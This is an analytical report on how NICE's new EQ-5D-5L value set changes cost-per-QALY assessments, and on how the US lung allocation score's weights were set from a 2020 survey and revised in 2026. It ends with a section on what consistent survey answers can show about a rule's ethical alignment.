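The formula scores answers to the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire that patients fill in during clinical trials. The questionnaire has one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work and housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version offers three answers to each question, which allows 3⁵ = 243 states of health. A version from 2009 offers five answers, from no problems to extreme problems, which allows 5⁵ = 3,125. The formula, called a "value set", turns each state into a number, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead.

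The numbers come from interviews with members of the public, using a method called time trade-off. An interviewer describes a health state and asks the person to imagine living in it for 10 years and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the person finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at 7 years, the state has a value of 7/10, or 0.7.

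Some people would rather die than live in the worst states. For such states, the interviewer in the newer version, composite time trade-off, adds 10 years in full health before the 10 years in the bad state, so the person has healthy years to give up. Someone who would accept 6 healthy years instead of the full 20 years gives up 4 of the 10 healthy years, and the state scores −0.4. Giving up all 10 produces the lowest possible value, −1.

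Nobody can value thousands of states, so people value some of them and a model estimates the rest. The model starts from full health and subtracts an amount, called a preference weight, for each problem, depending on its severity. The 1993 formula also subtracts an extra 0.269 once if any of the five answers is at the worst level, which affects 211 of the 243 states.

NICE multiplies the value of a patient's health state by the time spent in it to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Four years at 0.5 make 2 QALYs. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that the main result of an assessment is the extra cost of a new treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings. Since April 2026, NICE has compared this figure with a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

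The formula is fixed, but committees make the decisions. A committee can't give pain more weight for a particular group of patients, but it can accept other evidence about quality of life when the EQ-5D doesn't suit a condition. It also considers matters such as equality that the cost per QALY leaves out. A change in the weights therefore changes one important input to the decision but may not change the outcome. Cooper, a scientific adviser at NICE, likewise says in *Better data for better decisions* that the value set supplies data to NICE's assessment system and doesn't replace it.

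### The replacement that NICE turned down

NICE could have replaced the 1993 weights much sooner. In 2018, researchers published a value set for the five-level questionnaire, fitted to interviews with 996 people in England. The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that the reviewers had concerns about how some interviews were conducted and how the researchers treated logically inconsistent answers. Four other experts also raised concerns, and NICE decided not to use the value set.

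The researchers who produced the 2018 values rejected the criticisms and published a defence of their methods, as NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* acknowledges. The dispute remains unsettled, and many applied researchers kept using the values.

NICE kept the old formula and called for a new study with stricter quality control. Many trials had already moved to the five-level questionnaire, so analysts had to use a statistical model to convert its answers to the three-level scale, a step known as mapping. The 1993 weights remained in use for another eight years because NICE didn't trust the alternative, although nobody had shown that the public still agreed with them.

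### The 2023 interviews

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the new study, in which interviewers spoke to 1,200 adults from all four UK nations between January and September 2023, 92% of them by video call. Each person valued 10 of the study's 102 health states. Participants could mark any answers they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those. An independent team checked data quality at five points.

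The new formula gives more relative weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities than the 1993 formula does. The value of the worst state is similar, at −0.567 in the new formula and −0.594 in the 1993 one.

| | 1993 interviews | England set, published 2018 | 2023 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 3,395 | 996 | 1,200 |
| Answers per question | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Task | Time trade-off | Composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment | Composite time trade-off |
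| Model | Sum of deductions, plus 0.269 for any worst-level answer | Hybrid of the two tasks | Random-effects Tobit |
| Worst value | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed the switch in an interim methods statement, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug companies' trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry. Cheng and colleagues say the statement takes precedence over NICE's existing manuals and applies to all standard analyses for adults.

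### Why similar endpoints hide a large change

Both formulas run from about −0.6 to 1, but the new one gives most states in between a higher value. Cheng and colleagues used several methods to score 7,169 people who had answered the five-level questionnaire in the 2017 Health Survey for England. Converting the answers to the old scale gave an average of 0.833, while the new value set gave 0.891. The values of severe states rise the most, so the gap between poor and good health shrinks.

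This helps some treatments and harms others. Take two invented drugs that each cost an extra £30,000 per patient. The first gives patients two more years of life in a state worth 0.50 on the old scale. The second doesn't extend life but raises patients' health from 0.50 to 0.75 for four years. Each drug gains 1 QALY per patient, so both cost £30,000 per QALY.

Suppose the new value set puts the two states at 0.60 and 0.78. The first drug now gains 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 QALYs, and its cost falls to £25,000 per QALY. The second gains 4 × (0.78 − 0.60) = 0.72 QALYs, and its cost rises to about £41,700, well above the threshold.

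### Rerunning 39 past decisions

Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, measured this effect in real assessments. NICE gave them the economic models behind 39 decisions it published between 2016 and August 2024. They converted every health value in each model to the new scale and left everything else unchanged. The conversion used data from about 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire.

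| Treatments | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other conditions, life extended | 11 | Up in 7, down in 4 | Down in 7, up in 4 |
| Other conditions, life not extended | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

The direction was the same for every treatment in the first group and every treatment in the last, which included drugs for migraine, ulcerative colitis, psoriasis, eczema and sleep apnoea. Eleven decisions are too few for a reliable average across all such treatments, and the sample doesn't represent NICE's work as a whole because Biz and colleagues chose it to include enough of each type. But the direction follows from the shape of the two value sets, so it should hold more widely.

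These percentages don't measure how often decisions would have changed. Biz and colleagues published results based on list prices because companies' discounts are confidential, and a committee might have reached the same decision at a higher cost per QALY.

NICE doesn't expect much harm to patients' access. It points out that most treatments in the last group brought very small gains, so a small price cut could bring the cost per QALY back down. Whether the cut is small depends on the drug's price. A drug that gains 0.03 QALYs at £30,000 per QALY costs £900 more than the treatment it replaces. If its gain falls by 37.5%, the company has to cut the price by about £340 to keep the same cost per QALY. That is 3.4% of the price of a £10,000 drug, but about 34% of the price of a £1,000 drug.

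The drug industry is less confident. According to Lamb, its trade body reran 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. Lamb doesn't say how many medicines would be affected, and the industry has an interest in the result. So far, neither side has published the share of decisions that would flip.

It will also be difficult to measure the effect of the new value set from NICE's future decisions. NICE's threshold range, previously £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, rose by 17% to 25% in April 2026, four months before the new value set arrived. The increase makes every treatment easier to approve, including those whose cost per QALY rises because of the new weights. If the approval rate stays the same, the two changes may have offset each other.

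### Cutoffs that absorb the change

The value set also affects decisions through NICE's severity weighting. When a condition takes away much of the healthy life a person could expect, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained from treating it by 1.2 if the patient stands to lose between 12 and 18 QALYs, and by 1.7 if the loss is 18 or more. A patient can also qualify based on the proportion of future QALYs lost.

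NICE's Decision Support Unit, an academic group that advises it on methods, checked the 39 decisions above and 18 others that met or nearly met the cutoffs. Only two of the 57 would have had a lower severity weighting under the new value set. The cutoffs are far apart, so most estimates can change without crossing one. The estimated loss fell by 3 QALYs or more in two decisions, but the weighting stayed the same in one of them.

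A category can therefore stay the same even when the underlying number changes a lot. The switch raised the cost per QALY of some treatments by more than half, but an auditor who looked only at severity weightings would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

### Who gains and who loses

For its equality assessment, NICE reviewed 214 recent appraisals and found that 39 were of non-cancer treatments that didn't extend life. Those who might lose out include people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis, all of which can count as disabilities in law. People with cancer are likely to benefit. NICE accepts that some groups will be at a disadvantage, and plans to brief its committees about these groups and remind members how much flexibility they have.

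In its consultation, NICE proposed using the new value set only for evaluations that start after the change, and not reopening earlier guidance just because the weights differ. Two similar drugs could be assessed with different value sets depending on when their evaluations began. Reviewing all earlier guidance would be expensive, but without that review the 1993 preferences will continue to influence which treatments patients can get.

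### How much of the change is a change of preference?

NICE describes the new value set as a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. Its question-and-answer page, *The EQ-5D-5L*, qualifies this. People now seem less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, it says, but the difference between the two value sets also reflects the new questionnaire and better methods. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, gives a similar warning in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*.

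The five-level version of the questionnaire changed the wording of answers as well as their number. Its worst answer for mobility is being unable to walk about, which most people would consider less bad than being confined to bed, the worst answer in the three-level version. This change of wording alone could explain a lower weight on mobility.

The interviews differed too. Cheng and colleagues note that critics questioned the 1990s procedure because it treated states worse than death differently from other states, which made it doubtful whether values for the two kinds of state belonged on one scale. The newer interviews also took place by video call and let respondents withdraw an answer, and either change could affect the results.

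The worst value went from −0.594 in the first value set to −0.285 in the second and −0.567 in the third, which suggests that such differences matter. The England study's methods are a more likely explanation for the higher middle value than a change in preferences alone. That would require the public to have come to see the worst state as much less terrible and then returned almost exactly to its earlier view. The similarity of the first and last values is weak evidence that preferences were stable, because the questionnaires and methods behind them also differ.

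Even the two value sets for the five-level questionnaire give different results for very ill people. When Cheng and colleagues applied both to the 2017 survey, the averages were 0.885 with the England set and 0.891 with the new one, well within the 0.030 margin they had set in advance for equivalence. But among people who rated their own health as very bad, the averages were 0.313 with the England set and 0.243 with the new one. About 45% of the whole sample reported no problems and so scored 1 on both scales, which narrowed the gap between the overall averages. An auditor should test equivalence on the kinds of patients whose treatments NICE assesses, not only on the general public.

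### The same 1993 answers with a different model

The choice of statistical model alone can change which health problems seem to matter most. *The impact of demographic change on value set validity and obsolescence* (Jonker, 2024) fitted a modern model to the original 1993 interviews to study ageing. Its results can also be compared with the formula that Paul Dolan published in 1997 from the same interviews. The table shows the deduction for the worst answer to each question and its share of the sum of all five.

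| Worst answer for | 1997 formula | Share | Jonker's model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.314 | 25% | 0.34 | 21% |
| Self-care | 0.214 | 17% | 0.23 | 14% |
| Usual activities | 0.094 | 8% | 0.22 | 13% |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.386 | 31% | 0.47 | 29% |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.236 | 19% | 0.37 | 23% |

In Jonker's model, usual activities and anxiety or depression count for more, mobility and self-care count for less, and pain still counts the most. OHE describes the same pattern in the new value set and presents it as a sign that preferences have changed, but in Jonker's model the pattern appears in answers that people gave in 1993.

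The main reason is probably the extra 0.269 in the 1997 formula, which isn't tied to any one question. Jonker's model has no such term, so the separate deductions have to account for the whole loss. Dividing the 0.269 equally among the five questions narrows the differences but doesn't remove them, because in the old formula usual activities then accounts for 10% and anxiety or depression still accounts for 19%. Jonker also left out 125 respondents who gave too few answers or tended to give worse states higher values.

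Commentators have emphasised the direction of the shift in the new value set, but direction alone isn't good evidence that preferences changed. This comparison doesn't show that they stayed the same either. People may well care more about mental health than they did in 1993, and the shift could be larger than the one the model produces.

### An older population with the same preferences

Jonker asked whether a value set goes out of date as the population ages. He divided the 1993 respondents into eight groups by age and sex, and estimated a separate weight for each group on each of the five questions. The weights differed between groups. He then averaged them across the groups twice, once using each group's share of the UK population in 1997 and once using its share in 2022.

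The proportion of adults aged 55 or over rose from 33.5% to 40.5% between those years, but the largest change in the weights was only 0.01, in the deduction for the worst level of self-care. The population had aged much faster in Japan, where the proportion of adults aged 75 or over rose from about 8% to 19%. No deduction changed by more than 0.01 there or in the United States.

The effect is small because it is the product of two small numbers. If older people's deduction for a problem is 0.10 larger than younger people's, and their share of the population rises by 7 percentage points, the average deduction rises by 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007. Ageing would make a value set obsolete only if the age groups disagreed far more than they do. At least for age and sex, this weakens one of NICE's arguments for replacing the 1993 weights, that the population had changed. Jonker didn't test other changes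 in the UK population, such as those in ethnicity or education.

Jonker's method also assumes that each group's preferences stayed constant. Someone who was 30 in 1993 was 60 in 2023, and his updated weights assign that person the views of a 60-year-old in 1993. If people who grew up later think differently about depression, for example, and keep those views as they age, the reweighting won't capture the change. Jonker thinks preferences have probably shifted over time.

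### Comparisons that would isolate preferences

The clearest evidence would come from repeating a survey in the same country with the same questionnaire, interview and model. NICE cites comparisons of older and newer value sets elsewhere, including one from Asia (Liao and colleagues, 2026) and one from the Netherlands (Roudijk and Jonker, 2026), and says they show substantial changes in values over time. Roudijk and Jonker fitted a new value set for the three-level questionnaire after 20 years, so a change of questionnaire can't explain the difference. Any change in the interview or the model would still have to be ruled out.

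The UK researchers could have interviewed a second group in 2023 using the three-level questionnaire and the 1993 procedure. The difference between that group's values and the 1993 values would have measured the change in the public's preferences, and the difference between the two 2023 groups' values would have measured the effect of the new methods. The second group still couldn't have shown whether individuals had changed their minds, because it would have consisted of different people from the 1993 group.

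Researchers could still run a simpler check by fitting the same type of model to the 1993 and 2023 answers, which would remove one of the three rival explanations. The 1993 answers are in a public archive, and researchers can request the 2023 answers from EuroQol, the foundation that develops the EQ-5D. Without such a check, nobody can say when the 1993 values stopped matching what the public wanted, or how much the two differed by 2026. Jonker notes that value sets have no accepted expiry date and that there is no agreed rule for when to reassess them.

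Even an up-to-date value set would reflect only people's preferences about their own health, because that is what interviewers ask about in time trade-off. OHE reports that when researchers ask instead how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents would put better quality of life ahead of longer survival. The new value set shifts NICE's estimates in the opposite direction, towards treatments that extend life.

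## Does the US lung allocation score still reflect the priorities it was built on?

Since March 2023, a computer has ranked people waiting for a lung in the United States by a score out of 100. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's rules for allocating donated organs, based the score's weights partly on a 2020 survey of 196 people. There seems to be no published repeat of that survey, so nobody can say whether the same people, or others like them, would still give the same answers. Some of the weights differed from the survey results from the start. In May 2026, OPTN moved another weight away from the survey results, for reasons unrelated to any change in preferences.

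### How the score works

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for OPTN's Board, explains the formula. Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each of nine attributes. The patient's score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the attribute's weight. For example, a rating of 75.608 for medical urgency, which has a weight of 25%, adds 18.902 points. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

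The attributes serve six purposes. Medical urgency depends on how long the patient is likely to live over the next year without a transplant, and post-transplant survival on how long they are likely to live in the five years after one. "Candidate biology" gives points to people whose blood type, height or antibodies make it hard to find a compatible donor. Patients who joined the list before turning 18 get points, as do past living organ donors. "Placement efficiency" favours patients whose hospital is close to the donor's.

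A weight sets the maximum number of points, and a rating scale determines how much of that maximum each patient gets. The scales also contain value judgements. The urgency scale is steep for the sickest patients because, as Miller and Alcorn put it, a person who can wait four days loses a quarter of their access with each day. The scale for post-transplant survival is a straight line, so each extra day of survival adds the same number of points.

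A scale can also remove most of a weight's effect. Blood type had a weight of 5 points out of 100, but the original scale gave at most 0.455 points, to patients with type O, the hardest to match, and none to those with type AB.

### Turning comparisons into weights

The 2020 survey used the analytic hierarchy process, developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty. People compare the goals two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). In a discrete choice experiment, they would choose between patients instead.

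Suppose someone rates urgency as 2 times as important as survival, survival as 3 times as important as short travel, and urgency as 4 times as important as short travel. These answers fill a matrix, with the reverse comparisons as fractions:

| | Urgency | Survival | Short travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Short travel | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

Saaty's weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector. With three goals, multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root, and dividing each root by their total gives the same weights. The roots are 2.00, 1.14 and 0.44, which add up to 3.58, so the weights are 56% for urgency, 32% for survival and 12% for short travel.

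The answers don't quite fit together. If urgency counts twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as short travel, urgency should count six times as much as short travel, but the person said four. The consistency ratio measures this kind of mismatch in three steps:

1. Multiply each number in a row by the weight for its column, add up the results and divide by the row's own weight. For urgency, this is (1 × 0.558 + 2 × 0.320 + 4 × 0.122) / 0.558, or about 3.018. The other rows give the same number, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. With perfectly coherent answers it would equal 3, the number of goals.
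2. Subtract the number of goals and divide by one less than that number: (3.018 − 3) / 2 = 0.009.
3. Divide by the average result for matrices filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three goals. The consistency ratio is 0.009 / 0.58, or about 0.016.

Saaty suggested accepting ratios up to 0.10, so this person passes easily. Someone who gave the same first two answers but then rated short travel as twice as important as urgency would have circular preferences and a ratio of 0.63. People can also fail because the scale is too short. A person who thinks urgency is 5 times as important as survival, and survival 5 times as important as short travel, would have to rate urgency 25 times as important as short travel to be consistent. The highest answer available is 9, which gives a ratio of 0.101 and narrowly fails.

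The consistency ratio measures how consistent one person's answers are at one sitting. Suppose the person in the first example returns a year later and swaps urgency and survival in every comparison. The weights become 32% for urgency and 56% for survival, but the ratio is still 0.016. Two consistent sets of answers can contradict each other, so only a retest can show whether the priorities have lasted. The ratio also can't show whether different people agree, or whether they understood what they were comparing.

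### What 196 people said in 2020

*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 44% of participants were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients. Participants compared the six main goals in 15 pairs and answered one further question that split placement efficiency into two parts. The average participant finished in eight minutes, or about 30 seconds per comparison.

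The groups disagreed about what mattered most. Hospital professionals were the only group to put medical urgency first. Staff at organ recovery organisations put past living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. The old lung allocation score gave two thirds of its weight to urgency and one third to survival after a transplant. Every group wanted more weight on survival than that. Hospital professionals gave 56% to urgency and 44% to survival, while the general public gave 36% to urgency and 64% to survival.

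The overall result therefore depends on how much each group counts. Alcorn gives one set of weights in which all six groups count equally, so a small group has as much influence as the 86 or so hospital professionals. A simple average would change if the survey were repeated with a different mix of participants.

Participants also had little idea of what their answers would do. In October 2020, OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee, which had done the exercise too, looked at the rates of substitution that the answers implied. The minutes, published by OPTN (2020), give them in nautical miles:

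| Gain for a patient | Old policy | Committee's answers | Community's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less to live without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day longer to live after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

Based on the community's answers, a patient expected to live 99 days without a transplant would rank equally with one expected to live 100 days whose hospital was 27 miles closer. The figures for the two surveys apply only to distances long enough to need a flight. One committee member found the distances unsettling and would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, which would have supplied the numbers, but thought such surveys work less well with patients. That is debatable, since Skjoldborg and colleagues' arthritis patients completed one more than once. The member's remark suggests that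 the survey may have failed to measure what people wanted even on the day they answered.

### The weights hidden in the old policy

OPTN also wanted to know what it was already giving priority to, but the old policy had no overall weights. It sorted patients into 36 classes, mainly by zones around the donor hospital, and used medical priority only to rank patients within a class. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles away came after a much less urgent one at 200, because the first zone ended at 250.

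In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (2021), Stewart, Wood and colleagues recovered approximate weights by treating the computer's rankings as if they were a person's choices. They fitted a logit model for rankings to 6,466 lists for adult donors from 2018, each with about 400 patients. The resulting score reproduced the original rankings well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93.

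In the fitted score, each nautical mile lowers a patient's score by 0.007 points, and each point on the old 100-point medical score raises it by 0.040. To compare attributes, the researchers multiplied each weight by the attribute's full range. The farthest patient was 4,415 miles away, so distance could change the score by 30.9 points. Medical priority could change it by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Distance therefore accounts for 30.9 of the combined 38.4 points, or 81%.

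That percentage depends heavily on how far away the farthest patient is. Alcorn warns that a distance of 4,415 miles may not be feasible in practice, and that the percentage is far lower at less extreme distances. With the published weights and a limit of 1,000 miles, distance accounts for 48%. With a limit of 500 miles, it accounts for 32%, slightly less than medical priority. Rates of substitution don't depend on the limit, so 25 points of medical priority are worth about 143 miles in either case.

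Even the rate of substitution between distance and medical priority is an average of two extremes. Under the old policy, distance made no difference within a zone but completely overrode medical priority between zones. Stewart and colleagues also caution that the recovered weights may not be what the policymakers intended. A revealed preference analysis can describe what a rule does even if nobody ever held those preferences.

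### How closely the final weights followed the survey

The table compares the old policy and both sets of survey answers with the weights OPTN adopted, all in percent. The first three columns come from Alcorn, with one correction.

| | Old policy, recovered | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
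| Post-transplant survival | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Candidate biology | 5 | about 19 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Age | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living donors | none | 9 | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Distance or placement efficiency | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The correction is to the committee's figure for candidate biology, which was published as 10%. With that figure the column adds up to only 91%, and the rates of substitution in the committee's minutes imply about 19%. The old policy's 4% for age is also hard to compare with the later figures, because it favoured patients aged 12 and over for lungs from adult donors, while the later figures favour children.

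The 2023 score was much closer to the community's answers than the old policy had been, and it matched them exactly on placement efficiency. The largest differences were in urgency and survival, which received 7 and 6 more points than in the community's answers, and in past living donors, who received 6 fewer.

OPTN's documents give different figures for what the community wanted. Miller and Alcorn say respondents thought urgency and survival should each make up about a quarter of the score, but the group-weighted figures are 18% and 19%. They also say respondents gave candidate biology about 40%, but the table has 18%. The 40% may come from adding the 22% for children. An auditor would have to decide which figures are the baseline before testing for drift.

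Simulations strongly influenced the final weights. The committee tested different splits between urgency and survival, and chose 25% for each because that gave the highest combined survival before and after transplant. MIT researchers used machine learning to map how changing one weight would affect other goals. Their results suggested that a weight above 10% for blood type would leave patients with types A and AB worse off than the rest, and that raising the weight for children above 20% would do little to help them.

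The law also required OPTN to address certain aims, whatever the survey found. The National Organ Transplant Act requires allocation policies to address children's particular needs. A federal regulation known as the Final Rule requires OPTN to rank patients by urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently.

The committee's own judgement explains the low weight for past living donors. In an informal poll in October 2020, 10 of 15 members wanted to drop this priority, mainly because donors rarely need a lung. The final 5% was a compromise between that view and the survey's 11%.

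The committee also changed what one of the weights applied to. The survey question was about survival in the first year after a transplant, but the score uses survival over five years. Many participants had asked for a longer period in their comments, so the change probably suited them. But committee members said they would have given long-term survival a different weight, and some of the public might have too. Nobody measured how much weight the community would give to five-year survival.

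### What OPTN has monitored

OPTN published monitoring reports after six months, one year, 18 months and two years. In the first year, transplants rose 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list (OPTN, 2024). Deaths and removals of patients who had become too sick fell 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* shows that six-month survival after a transplant stayed the same.

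These are comparisons of one period with the next, so the score may not explain all of the improvement. The supply of donor lungs also grew significantly, according to OPTN/SRTR's 2024 annual report.

Monitoring caught one problem early. OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reports that transplants for patients with blood type O fell from 646 to 601 over the first six months. OPTN changed how the score treats blood type on 27 September 2023, and the transplant rate for type O then rose. Blood type kept its 5% weight in later versions of the table, so the change must have been to the rating scale. That scale mattered more than the weight, but the survey had not covered rating scales.

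The problem didn't go away completely. Type O patients can accept only type O lungs, but at the two-year review in May 2025, OPTN (2025) noted that about 14.5% of lungs from type O donors still went to patients with other blood types. The committee discussed access for type O patients again in October 2025, according to its minutes (OPTN, 2025). *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review article, also finds that disparities persist for these patients and for those with many antibodies.

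The two-year review also found that patients with diseases of the lung's blood vessels, such as pulmonary hypertension, were more likely than others to die or become too sick for a transplant while waiting, even when a review board had raised their score. The committee thought the score might be measuring these patients' urgency badly. That would be an error in predicting survival, and changing the weight on urgency for everyone would be a poor way to fix it.

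The reports cover every attribute in the score, exceptions, multi-organ transplants, and the size and location of hospitals, but not what people think the weights should be. The committee's vice chair said in May 2025 that it was encouraging to see its goals being met, and the evidence for that was the outcomes.

### The 2026 change of weights

The weights themselves changed for the first time in 2026, because recovery organisations sometimes skip patients on the ranked list and offer an organ to someone lower down. The federal agency that oversees OPTN found that this had become more common after the new score came in. A score that gives little weight to distance puts patients from many distant hospitals near the top of the list, which makes offers harder to organise.

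In response, the weight on placement efficiency rose from 10% to 15%, and all the other weights fell by the same proportion, about 5.6%, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026). One distance scale replaced the previous two. According to a public comment on the update, the change took effect on 7 May 2026.

The other weights were cut in proportion, so the trade-offs among them are unchanged, and urgency still counts as much as survival. But adding five points to placement efficiency raised its weight relative to each of the others by more than half. Its maximum used to be worth 40% of the maximum for urgency (10 / 25) and is now worth 64% (15 / 23.6).

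The lung committee's members were unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score while skipping was already declining, according to the November 2025 Board minutes (OPTN, 2025). They voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, for the version of the change they considered most responsible if the Board insisted on acting. In simulations, that version reduced travel and avoided most of the harm to children and patients with type O blood, but short patients remained at risk.

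The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) strongly opposed the change. ISHLT (2026) argues that skipping had already fallen back to its level before the new score by the time the Board met, and that the Board used an emergency procedure without showing there was an emergency. OPTN concedes in its proposal that the new weights won't eliminate skipping.

The change wasn't a response to new preferences. In 2020, both the community and the committee ranked placement efficiency last of the six goals. The new weight of 15% is 1.5 times the community's figure.

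### Has anyone asked again?

Almost immediately, in October 2020, the committee's vice chair asked whether OPTN would send the exercise out again to get more responses. According to OPTN, staff replied that there was no time before the first simulations, but that they could share it again during public comment. The committee itself planned to retake the exercise two days later. By then, members had spent a meeting discussing the earlier results, so any changes in their answers would have reflected that discussion rather than how stable their first answers were.

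OPTN has consulted the public twice on specific weights. In 2021, most responses supported the proposed score. OPTN opened the 2026 consultation only after the new weights were in use. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups complained that OPTN had made the decision without communicating clearly with the public or involving patients. When comments closed on 3 July, the Board had not yet decided whether to make the change permanent.

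Comments on a proposal can't replace a second wave of the survey. People who object are more likely to write, and many of the 2026 comments repeat the same letter. Some versions say that the five points came from the "biological disadvantage" category, when they came from every category except efficiency. One commenter on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gave something like a stated preference, asking for urgency to stay at 25 points and for past living donors to get more than 4.7.

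A useful retest would repeat the original comparisons, so the results could be compared with those from 2020, and add a discrete choice experiment with real distances and survival times. Without the experiment, the retest might only show that people still give the same answers to questions they find hard to interpret. It would also need to repeat some questions within the session to measure noise.

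### Good outcomes and current priorities

Falling deaths on the waiting list show that the score does some good. But the monitoring reports, like the donor-organ rule's decision log, would look the same if everyone who took part in 2020 now wanted to give children half as much priority.

Many different sets of weights would also have produced good results. These are some of the simulations that Miller and Alcorn report from before the launch:

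| Weights for urgency, survival and efficiency | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance, nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| 25%, 25%, 10% (adopted) | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| 22.5%, 22.5%, 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| 33.3%, 16.7%, 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |

Every version cut deaths on the waiting list by more than a third. The version in the last row had the fewest deaths, but it gave urgency twice as much weight as survival, which no group in the survey wanted. If OPTN had adopted it, the monitoring reports would probably have looked just as encouraging, even though the weights would have been further from the community's answers.

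A defender of outcome monitoring could reply that a 25% weight matters to people only for the outcomes it produces. People gave weight to urgency because they didn't want patients to die waiting, and fewer patients now do. The number of lives saved may also be a better guide to what people want than eight minutes of abstract comparisons, especially when a committee member says that seeing the consequences would have changed their answers.

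This reply works well when one set of weights is better on every outcome that people care about. It doesn't help with a choice between the second and third rows of the table, where a median journey 70 miles shorter comes with nine more deaths. Whether the shorter journey is worth those deaths is a judgment that can't be decided from the outcomes alone. The 2026 dispute involves the same kind of choice, between easier placement and access for patients who are hard to match.

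Some of the priorities also have little to do with outcomes. Committee members defended priority for children partly on the "fair innings" principle, that a 14-year-old has a stronger claim than a 50-year-old, even if the older patient would survive longer with the new lungs. Past living donors get points partly out of fairness, because they gave an organ. Survival figures can't show whether the public still accepts either reason.

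OPTN could combine the two kinds of monitoring by surveying patients, professionals and the public about outcomes. The survey could describe two versions of the score by their expected deaths, travel distances, and transplant rates for children and for each blood type, and ask which version people would prefer. OPTN's simulations already produce these figures.

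## What do consistent answers show about ethical alignment?

Suppose the donor-organ rule passes every check so far. People repeat their answers in a retest, a child still counts as about three years of life, and the panel rarely disagrees with the rule. The hospital might then call the rule ethically aligned, meaning that its decisions are morally acceptable and not merely popular with the people who took the survey. Its argument would go like this:

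1. People give the same answers when asked again, so they have stable preferences about these cases.
2. The rule predicts their answers, so its weights capture those preferences.
3. People would want the same thing if the patients were real.
4. The people surveyed are the ones whose preferences should count.
5. Their preferences are morally acceptable, and they would accept a rule that follows them.

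Retests and panels can support the first two steps, although even these can fail. They provide little or no evidence for the other three.

### A ceiling on what a survey can measure

Consistency matters because a rule can't match preferences that change at random. Measurement theory, the statistics behind psychological tests, sets a limit on what an inconsistent measure can do. Suppose each person's score in a survey is the sum of a stable part and random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part. If the error is unrelated to anything else, then

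correlation of score with criterion = √reliability × correlation of stable part with criterion

The criterion is whatever the survey is supposed to reflect, such as a person's considered moral view. The survey score's correlation with any criterion can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, because the correlation between the error-free score and the criterion can't exceed 1. A reliability of 0.64 therefore caps the correlation at 0.80. If the criterion is measured with the same reliability, the cap falls to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

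The correlation between two waves is the usual estimate of reliability. For the sacrificial dilemmas that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong retested, it was 0.66, so the answers' correlation with any other measure can be at most about 0.81. Psychologists often call a willingness to kill one person to save several "utilitarian", as if it came from impartial concern for everyone's welfare. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* compares people's answers to such dilemmas with their views on matters such as giving a significant part of one's income to life-saving charities, and reports no relationship. People answer these dilemmas fairly consistently, but their answers don't measure impartial concern.

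The stable part of people's scores reflects any habit that repeats, as well as their values. Suppose 40% of the variation in scores comes from people's values, 24% from a habit of looking only at the easiest number on the screen, and 36% from chance. The reliability is then 0.64, which limits the correlation between scores and values to at most √0.64, or 0.80. The actual correlation is √0.40, or 0.63. A retest would give the same reliability if the whole 64% came from values.

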